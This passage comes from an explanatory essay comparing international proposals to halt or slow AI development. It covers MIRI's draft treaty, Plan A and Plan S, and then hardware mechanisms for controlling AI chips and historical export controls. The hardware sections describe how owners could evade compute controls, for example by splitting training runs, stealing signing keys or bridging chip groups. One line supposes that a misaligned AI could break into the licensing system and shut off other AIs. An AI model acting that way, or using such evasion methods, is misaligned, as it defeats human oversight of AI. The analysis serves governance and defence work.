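Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and give the inspectorate a register of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Ownership would not change, and large data centres could stay where they are. A university with a hundred H100s, however, might have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

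Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a month, and 100 could do it in less than ten months. The agreement would therefore ban clusters that are big enough for illegal training but that inspectors might well miss.

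To make up for this, investigators would check chip sellers' records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and protect and reward whistleblowers. Article X also lets countries request inspections at short notice. As drafted, though, the Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would keep using its own spies and satellites, but neither would be guaranteed access to the other's sites.

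*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of fifteen countries approve inspections by majority vote. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten rotate. This would make inspections harder to block, but it would also give an international body power over both superpowers. That makes either one less likely to sign, and it brings the treaty closer to the world government that critics of a pause fear.

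New chips would be easier to control. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Article VII would require each facility to show that its chips aren't doing forbidden training or research, or shut down.

Article XII covers countries and companies that try to build superintelligence anyway. The penalties start with trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, governments could use cyberattacks or military force against the facility doing the work, but they would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the work had stopped. A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. During that year, the others could make sure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence, so it might have to give up many of its chips.

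### Restricting research

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer chips, such models could soon be trained on machines that inspectors weren't monitoring. The article also restricts work on methods for training one model across many sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. The inspectorate would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Research on medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would remain legal.

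Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it's necessary here partly because steady algorithmic progress would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. A single invention could also use up the safety margin without warning. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. And somebody might find a way to build AI with so little computing that limits on chips wouldn't help at all.

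Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so investigators could interview many of them. They cite precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

Matthew Barnett predicted this policing of publications. It would be harder than the small number of experts makes it seem, because a student can try out a training method on one gaming card, and the estimate leaves out everyone who could learn the necessary skills from papers that are already public. The restrictions would also affect more than AI, because a better way to make AI chips is often a better way to make processors for phones and laptops.

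The agreement lets people run existing models, provided they don't use them for restricted research. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would need to control inference too, which would be more invasive. The assumption that no such model exists seems less safe than it did in November 2025. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government has since temporarily banned Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism.

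### Other places to draw the line

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. According to the treaty text on the book's website, its own limit of 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time.

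Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a much less detailed treaty in 2023. Its main provision is a worldwide cap on the compute a developer may use to train a model. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes one cap on training compute and another on how fast a finished system may run.

| Proposal | Where it draws the line | Smallest owner it would directly affect |
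|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nine top graphics processors of 2024 | A small company or university laboratory |
| MIRI | More than 16 H100s, or training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A well-funded university laboratory |
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above a cap that governments agree on | AI developers near the cap |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, or running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | A handful of the largest AI companies |

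Aguirre's limit on training is a thousand times as high as MIRI's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach it, and his speed limit is roughly that cluster's peak speed. His caps would probably have allowed every model that existed when he wrote, whereas MIRI's would forbid many of them. A high cap affects far fewer people and is far easier to enforce, because inspectors only have to find enormous data centres. But it offers no protection if the dangerous amount turns out to be 10²⁶ FLOP, and with algorithmic progress of sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would need only 10²⁶ in about 15 months.

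### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an agreement that would slow AI down without freezing it. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no agreement, so the United States and China limit what AI can do and raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted people, they pause and use it to work out how to build superintelligence safely, which they do in 2040. If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

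In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the two countries would control the chips. The governments would tell the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Investigators would trace existing chips through electricity use and the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nearly all the chips would then go to licensed data centres ("whitesites"), and each country could inspect the other's sites.

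The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be 15,000 chips for every million H100s in the world, enough to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months. That would be a disaster under MIRI's agreement, which is meant to stop anyone from training such a model, but it might not be under Plan A, because legal AI would keep improving and hidden projects would have to catch up. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody can test that figure, and a hidden project could also use any methods the legal companies had published.

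Plan A bans those companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but requires them to release the research behind their models so that anyone with similar compute can build something comparable. The aim is to prevent any one company or government from controlling AI. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports the project's prediction that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. He is less confident that it would work, because a government could adopt the open-weight ban without requiring companies to publish their research.

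The research published under Plan A would also make limits on hardware harder to maintain, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict work on such algorithms for this reason, whereas Plan A would share most of it around the world. Under Plan A, inspectors could see what everyone was working on, and governments could agree to ban particular methods. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and the two countries eventually ban it, but only after other researchers have heard about the results.

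Alexander argues that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university has, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and neither country could trust the other to keep the agreement. He thinks this point could be delayed without much sacrifice, but that preventing it entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

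Plan A would also let each country disable the other's AI chips. Cryptographic software on the chips would eventually let either government halt them, and data centres would have cruder kill switches until the software was ready. A country that attacked its rival's chips could expect to lose its own, which supporters call mutually assured compute destruction.

A blog post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the scenario explains how the countries could destroy each other's computing but not how they would settle disputes. In the episode about AI that learns on the job, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without a better procedure. Radar can detect nuclear missiles in flight, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous.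 A country might also disable everybody's chips for other reasons, such as its own economy depending on them less.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but thought even a loose arrangement would be better than none. MIRI's draft has the structure the critic wants, with fixed limits, deadlines for settling disputes and a list of approved methods. But fixed rules are easier to write for a halt than for AI that is supposed to become more powerful every year.

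### Shutting it all down

The AI Futures Project also considers letting AI companies race, using an American lead to buy some time for safety work, sabotaging China's AI projects, and a complete shutdown (Plan S). According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team sympathises with Plan S but expects that an agreement would be hard to reach and unstable. It thinks governments need continued progress and a share of the benefits to stay in an agreement.

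Alexander supports this with the history of arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a shutdown collapsed after 20 years, the countries would be racing again, with better algorithms than before unless the research ban had worked.

Soares prefers Plan S. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He thinks people who used AI to solve the safety problem would probably settle on wrong answers and carry on anyway. But he sees a chance that Plan A would produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to shut everything down.

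The disagreement is therefore partly about which failure is more likely. Plan S fails if countries lose patience before anyone has made AI safe. Plan A fails if its AI is already too dangerous to use for safety research, or if it gives people false confidence. Switching from Plan A to Plan S is easier than the reverse, since countries that had already located the chips and put them under inspection could switch them off.

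In 2026 some supporters of a shutdown went further and called for governments to systematically dismantle the supply chain for AI computing. Knaan Harpaz's proposal would only stop the production of new data-centre chips, so factories could start again. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the supply chain in their own draft. They write that if existing chips remain, a country that breaks the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the milder version partly because it seemed more politically realistic and would let people keep using today's AI.

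Dismantling the industry would protect the world better against a sudden breakdown than either MIRI's draft or Plan A, but it would do much more damage if the fears about AI turned out to be wrong. The most advanced factories make chips for phones, cars, hospitals and scientific laboratories, so closing them would affect all of these. A government might be able to remove only the equipment used solely for AI chips, such as the production lines for their high-speed memory. But a country that kept an advanced factory for phone processors would also keep much of the machinery and expertise needed to make AI chips again.

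### The dispute about surveillance

The critic's most serious complaint is about privacy. Plan A would move nearly all AI hardware into inspected data centres. Inspectors would attach optical taps, which copy the light passing through a fibre-optic cable, and could then read the traffic as ordinary text. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that in this scenario people would use AI for almost everything important, including running businesses, designing products and planning election campaigns, so a government that could read the traffic could spy on nearly anything.

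The AI Futures Project's plan includes a protection called zero data retention, under which a company doesn't store what its customers type or what the AI replies. But the critic reports that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would run with full protection. Another 100 million would have probabilistic protection, which presumably means that the system keeps a random sample of conversations, and up to 100 billion would have none.

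The fully private share would be tiny. By the arithmetic in the previous section, 100,000 H100s could run at most about four million copies of a large model at once, and probably far fewer. That might be enough for many people to ask an occasional private question, but not for companies, newspapers and political parties to do their work in private. The second group is much larger, at least on paper, with 100 million chips that could run up to four billion copies. People's privacy would therefore depend mainly on how large a sample the system kept and who could read it.

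Even these protections might not last. If the United States broke its promises about chips, China would find out and could retaliate, and vice versa. But neither country would have much reason to retaliate if the other read its own citizens' conversations. The critic concludes that Plan A includes a way to enforce the rest of the agreement but no way to enforce privacy. Because Plan A bans new open-weight models, people also couldn't avoid the taps by running an up-to-date model on their own computers.

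Alexander defends Plan A against the broader charge that regulating AI chips would create a surveillance state. Under the rules he lists, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. He compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, and guesses that they would turn chipmaking from an industry with average regulation into one of the most heavily regulated. Prices might rise by a few percent. He says nobody would need a licence for a laptop or have their computer searched for old open-weight models. There would be no new ones because big companies would stop making them, which he accepts is a real loss of freedom.

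He also argues that people already tolerate worse. In January 2026, he writes, the Trump administration introduced rules that make AI chipmakers check their customers' identity and physical security, and he doubts that most of Plan A's critics noticed. Companies also already read some conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

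Most of this is persuasive about chips. A register of data centres reveals very little about anyone's private life, and "police state" is a poor description of it. But Alexander's list of rules leaves out the taps, which alarm the critic most, and a government could adopt every rule on the list without being able to read anyone's conversations.

Replying to the critic, a Plan A author didn't deny the danger but argued that surveillance would be even worse if governments raced or sabotaged each other, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. Only Plan S could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. The author also wrote that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. When a reader objected that terrorists could then use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, the author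 replied that they probably would eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

This concession matters because if the agreement doesn't need these restrictions, a government that wants to join could leave them out. But another reader pointed out that it could also leave out the protections. Any plan that shares power has a similar version in which the governments in charge keep it all, and they would have reason to prefer that version. Plan A's author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than one dictator.

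Other readers questioned whether Plan A would change much, since the US government can already obtain conversations from American AI companies and few people run models at home. One reader expected private models to disappear anyway, for economic reasons or because governments would ban them, and thought companies in Plan A's world might compete for customers by offering better privacy. Another replied that the government now generally has to suspect a crime and demand specific records, which is very different from having equipment on the cable.

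The critic thought open-weight models were unlikely to survive, but did not see this as a reason to give up on them. Small companies can use such models to offer private services, and a medium-sized business can run one on its own servers. As with encryption, having these models available may protect even people who never use them, because the government can't assume that everyone who does use them has something to hide.

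The critic is more convincing about what Plan A would make possible, but its supporters are more convincing when they say that privacy may disappear without it. A narrower check could remove much of the disagreement. Inspectors trying to detect a secret training run need to know what kind of work the chips are doing, but may not need to know what anyone typed. MIRI's inspectorate could, for instance, limit how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast connections. But both plans also try to stop AI from doing forbidden research, and inspectors would probably have to read some of the AI's output to recognise such research.

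### When the rules would reach household machines

Aguirre's caps and the treaty by Miotti and Wasil would not affect household computers as long as the thresholds stayed high. MIRI's limit wouldn't apply to any single household machine either, at least at first. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That's about right for good gaming cards, though an ordinary laptop is far slower. At that ratio, it would take about 50 to 160 gaming PCs in one place to exceed the limit. Hardly anyone has that many at home, but a large internet café or an animation studio might. The draft counts any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so MIRI would have to decide whether to exempt such places.

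The 16-chip limit would have to fall if algorithms kept improving. It would reach the level of one top gaming card in four years if progress were threefold each year, or in two and a half if it were sixfold. A single card has too little memory to train a large model, so it would be less dangerous than the original 16 chips. Still, the research ban would have to work very well to keep household machines out of the agreement for the decades MIRI has in mind. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

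Plan A has an explicit rule for consumer hardware, meant to stop anyone from secretly linking enough phones and PCs to train a frontier model. If production were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments could introduce cap-and-trade, issuing a fixed number of permits that manufacturers could buy and sell. They could also require chips that can't train AI, which manufacturers could make without limit. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, but an economic boom driven by AI could bring this forward. Alexander expects buyers to face nothing worse than a temporary tax.

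The number of machines is an odd basis for the rule, because better algorithms matter much more. If the compute needed to match today's best models fell threefold each year, the number of machines needed would fall from the earlier estimate of 450 million to about 23,000 after nine years, while production would barely have doubled. Defences might have improved enough by then to make such a model harmless. If they hadn't, Plan A's limit on consumer hardware would come years too late.

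Dismantling the supply chain would affect households soonest. People could keep their phones, but once the advanced factories closed, they couldn't replace them with anything as good. Under Plan A, people could keep buying faster phones and laptops if engineers could design a chip that blocks AI training but runs everything else.

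## Whether hardware can be built to refuse certain uses

Plan A's rule for household computers would work best with a chip that can't train AI but runs everything else. Such a chip would also answer Doctorow's objection, since owners would lose only the ability to train AI. A theorem from 1951 rules out a perfect version, but engineers can still build cruder limits, and some may be good enough for data centres.

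### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behaviour, unless every program has that behaviour or none does. "Behaviour" here means the results a program produces when it runs, not the wording of its code. A filter can check whether the code contains the word "train", but a programmer can easily avoid the word.

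No checker can always tell whether a program will train a banned model. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and trains the banned model if it finds one. Mathematicians have been looking for such a number since 1742 without success, and the checker would have to settle whether one exists. Any other program could replace the search, with training to begin when it finishes, so a perfect checker could tell whether any program will eventually finish. Turing's work implies that no procedure can do that.

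The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of possible states, so in principle somebody could check them all, but a chip with gigabytes of memory has far too many. It's more practical to accept some mistakes and have a checker reject every program that it can't prove harmless, though it will also reject many harmless ones. Or a manufacturer can make a chip that runs only software with an approved digital signature, as an iPhone does. This avoids the theorem by letting whoever signs the programs decide what runs, which is what Doctorow fears.

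Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding, which graphics and scientific simulations also do a lot of, so a chip has to recognise training from its overall pattern. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. The people whose computing it monitored weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who are.

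Even with honest users, 95% accuracy could cause many false alarms. If 100 jobs out of 10,000 are AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. An inspector could investigate the flagged jobs, but a chip that automatically and wrongly shut down 495 jobs would be much harder to sell.

### Limits that ignore the purpose

A chip can have limited speed, memory or connections to other chips without recognising the programs it runs. Gaming cards already come fairly close to what Plan A proposes, because their limited memory and connections make them poor at training large models but don't spoil games. But the same approach wouldn't stop people from running a small downloaded model, because modern games need about as much speed and memory as such a model does.

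The limits could also be switched on only after an alarm. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran a language model's calculations. Cutting the L2 cache, a store of data shared by all the chip's processors, to an eighth of its size slowed the chip by up to 80% when it was reading a prompt, but hardly affected it when it was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. The extra circuitry needed to impose these restrictions would be tiny.

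This is more selective than switching off the whole chip, but it singles out programs by their pattern of memory use rather than their purpose, so a harmless program with the same pattern would slow down too. Somebody also has to decide when to raise the alarm, and Ma and Forzani leave that problem to others.

### How the main mechanisms would work

Most hardware-enabled mechanisms depend on digital signatures. Each chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

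For a location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method has worked in a demonstration with H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Its main weakness is that the key could be stolen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that nobody is sure whether current chips could protect it from an attacker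 with physical access.

Usage reports would work rather like an electricity meter. The chip counts its operations and signs the total for an inspector. H100s already count operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also warn that developers could divide their work among several data centres. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open-weight model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have reported this as 58 unrelated jobs of 10²² FLOP, the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require approval.

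To catch this, an inspector could ask for a record of the training. The developer would regularly save copies of the unfinished model and note which data it was trained on next. The inspector would then repeat a few stretches of the training to see whether they produced the same results. Researchers have described the idea in some detail, but nobody has shown that it is both secure and efficient for large models.

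Expiring licences would stop a chip unless a regulator kept approving its use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip, which would work as follows:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it to the regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The regulator signs the number and returns it as a licence. Since the number is new each time, an old licence won't work again.
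3. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.

The allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

The same design lets the regulator stop a chip remotely by not renewing its licence. This works even on a hidden chip with no internet connection, to which nobody can reliably send an "off" signal. Plan A would give each country power over the other's chips, and that power could take this form.

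Limits on interconnection would leave each chip at full speed but restrict how many others it could work with. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. The manufacturer could permanently assign chips to a group and allow fast connections only within it, or each chip could check the identity of the others and enforce a cap that a regulator could change. Someone who tampered with a few chips could use them as bridges between groups.

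Better training methods are a more serious threat to these limits. One proposal would limit a chip's communication outside its group to less than one gigabyte a second. The 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 was trained at several sites that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, an update is 20 gigabytes, so even a single link at the proposed limit could send it in about 20 seconds.

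### How ready they are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A rating of "requires R&D" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D to resist strong tampering | They don't show who is using the chip |
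| Usage reports from a counter on the chip | Requires R&D | Developers can split up their work |
| Expiring licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | A thief could steal the signing key |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside networks | Some training methods need little communication |
| Remote stop | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Other countries may not accept who controls it |

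Only location checks have come close to routine use. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that shows data-centre operators where their chips are and how well they are working. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It is read-only, so it can't change how a chip works or switch it off.

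An industry association that includes Nvidia had called location requirements in a US bill new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. He also says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip can be where it should be while somebody in another country rents it over the internet, a limit that better engineering won't remove.

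The other mechanisms will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters secure enough for regulation, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, which makes five and a half to eight years in total. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, eight H100s could by then train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or none of the new safeguards.

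A regulator that needs to act quickly could start with software. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that updating the built-in software of some existing chips could let them support expiring licences within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a system as very unlikely to withstand a government's attempts to bypass it, but suggests that cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to combine licences, limits on operations and fixed groups of chips into a global "pause button". They accept that the parts requiring new hardware aren't ready.

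### When the owner is the attacker

Computer security usually protects an owner from outsiders, but hardware that refuses certain uses has to be secure against the owner, who has the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

Petrie thinks the number of security blocks would give the defender an unusual advantage. An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but here would have to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat the work on thousands of chips. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against skilled physical attacks. Larger blocks might answer that objection. If each needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still occupy only about 5% of an H100, although a chipmaker would notice the loss.

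*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out an alternative, which is to put one supervising processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a case that erases its secrets if anybody opens it. One case is easier to strengthen than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single flaw in the processor could defeat the whole system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems as severe and unsolved, and warns that a flaw might mean replacing millions of chips. At around $30,000 per chip, replacing a million would cost $30 billion.

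Even a government with the best laboratories would struggle to modify thousands of chips one at a time. It would do better to insert a hidden flaw in the design or at the factory, so that every chip had it. To detect this, Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. Ansari argues that safeguards against governments should aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible, as nuclear inspections do. This is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members can punish cheating, but it offers less protection against a group that needs to cheat only once.

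### Earlier attempts

Since around 2000, the computer industry has used "trusted computing" to mean hardware that can prove to an outsider which software a machine is running. It can protect people from malicious software, but it can also help film studios prevent a computer's owner from copying their films. Intel's version, SGX, created a sealed area inside the processor that was meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. Programs for playing 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs relied on SGX.

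Ansari calls the history of SGX, a security feature in Intel processors, cautionary because researchers repeatedly broke its protection. Intel then left it out of newer consumer processors. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs needed SGX to play on a PC, so people who had bought them couldn't play them on a new one. Security features on phones have a better record, and Aguirre wants AI chips to have similar ones.

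Copy protection is also an imperfect guide to how well a lock on AI chips would hold, because a film extracted once can be copied for everybody, while each AI chip has to be unlocked separately. That difference favours the regulator unless an attacker finds a software flaw or steals a key that works on every chip.

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining came closer to blocking a particular use. In 2021 miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find them, so Nvidia sold cards designed to detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed. The limiter failed, which is a bad sign for chips meant to block AI training, because Ethereum mining was a fixed, published calculation, whereas AI developers can change their methods. The failure is weaker evidence against simple limits on memory or connections, which don't depend on recognising the calculation.

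### One switch for many machines

A working stop switch can also do damage. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia argued that building one into its chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and listed machines that use its processors, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises a further argument that users can turn off an optional software feature and manufacturers can repair it, but neither is possible with a control fixed in the hardware.

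Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose such controls, and its examples are somewhat misleading. Most proposals cover only high-end data-centre chips, which O'Gara and colleagues put at fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2023. A stop order for those chips wouldn't affect a processor inside a scanner, though it could affect a hospital that relied on AI in a data centre.

Today the harm would probably fall far short of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of ten trillion dollars is about a tenth of a year's world output, equivalent to stopping the entire economy for more than a month. But the danger would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

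Petrie considers several ways the system could fail. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, nobody could issue licences, and the chips would stop permanently. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and the stop switch would no longer work. A network failure could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Barnett and Scher add that a misaligned AI might break into the system and shut off other AIs.

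His remedies include encrypted backups of the key in different places, and a separate key for each batch of chips so that one theft wouldn't affect them all. Licences could last several days, giving engineers time to restore a connection or deliver new licences on a storage device. But longer licences would also delay a shutdown. If they lasted a week, 10,000 H100s could do another 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after the regulator had decided to halt them, more than twice what MIRI's draft treaty allows for any training run.

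Chips could also slow down instead of stopping when a licence expired. Ansari describes a proposal to cut them to 1% of normal performance. That might keep a few essential services running after a mistake, if their operators had planned for it.

Designers want the supervising processor to be open source so that anybody can inspect it for hidden features. They also want to limit what it reports. A chip could sign a count of its operations, or a fingerprint of the training data, without sending the data or anyone's conversations. These reports would probably contain too little information to enforce a ban on particular kinds of research.

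The most important safeguard is to divide the signing key. Suppose five organisations each hold a share, and any three can issue a licence. If each has a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, thieves have about a 0.1% chance of getting three. If each also has a 5% chance of being unavailable at a given moment, the chance that too few remain to issue licences is also about 0.1%. Requiring all five to sign would make theft nearly useless, but at least one would be unavailable 23% of the time. The percentages are invented, and a flaw in software that all five used would make the real risks higher.

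Dividing a key among five offices of the same government would protect it from thieves, but a ruler who controlled all five could still use the switch against opponents or foreign countries. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen set of governments. Ansari thinks many countries would reject a remote stop that gave a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over their computers. Sharing control might persuade some of them to accept it, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments would hold the shares or what would happen if they disagreed.

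## What happened when governments restricted computers and encryption

Chips that block forbidden computations are mostly still at the design stage, but governments have restricted computers by simpler means since the early Cold War, usually by requiring exporters to get permission. They wanted to hold back military rivals, not prevent human extinction, so their experience is an imperfect guide to a treaty on AI. But it offers evidence about what officials do when home computers become powerful enough to reach a legal limit, and about how much hardware smugglers can move despite the restrictions.

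### Supercomputers

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, a committee in Paris, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers copied IBM's mainframes and stayed years behind. Nobody can say how much of that lag the controls caused, because Soviet industry also struggled to make many goods that were not embargoed.

To decide which computers needed an export licence, US officials scored them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They worked out each processor's score from its specifications:

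score = R × (1/3 + W/96)

R is how many million operations the processor can do per second, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of one. When several processors shared a memory, each one after the first counted for three-quarters of its score. A computer with four 600-MTOPS processors scored 1,950 MTOPS, and adding a fifth raised the score to 2,400. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warns that a machine with a high score is fast in principle but not necessarily good at any particular job.

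In 1996 the government raised the licensing threshold for most exports from 1,500 MTOPS to 2,000. It also sorted countries into four tiers of increasing security concern, according to GAO. President Clinton's administration raised the limit from 2,000 to 85,000 in a series of announcements during his last year in office (The Register, 2001). In January 2002 his successor announced another increase, to 190,000 (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002).

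That is a 95-fold increase in six years. Processors that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become only 16 times as fast in that time, so faster chips can't explain the whole increase. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each server, and officials were presumably becoming more willing to allow the machines to be exported.

The best-known case of export limits affecting an ordinary computer came in August 1999, when Apple announced the Power Mac G4. It was a desktop for people such as designers and video editors, but it scored more than 2,000 MTOPS, so Apple needed government clearance to sell it in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but Congress had six months to review it before it took effect. Apple responded with a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer.

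The government let the higher limit take effect rather than keep treating a desktop computer as a military good. This is a counterexample to the worry that a fixed limit must end up covering household computers as technology improves. However, few officials thought that a Power Mac in the wrong hands could end civilisation, and they might have kept the old limit if they had.

### What the studies and audits found

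Much of the argument for relaxing the controls came from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded in *Building on the Basics* that governments could not effectively control exports of some computers, and tried to establish how powerful a computer had to be for controls to work. They also reviewed which US government applications needed high-performance machines. A limit makes sense only if it is high enough to enforce and low enough to keep something important out of a rival's reach. Clinton based much of his October 1995 policy change on the study.

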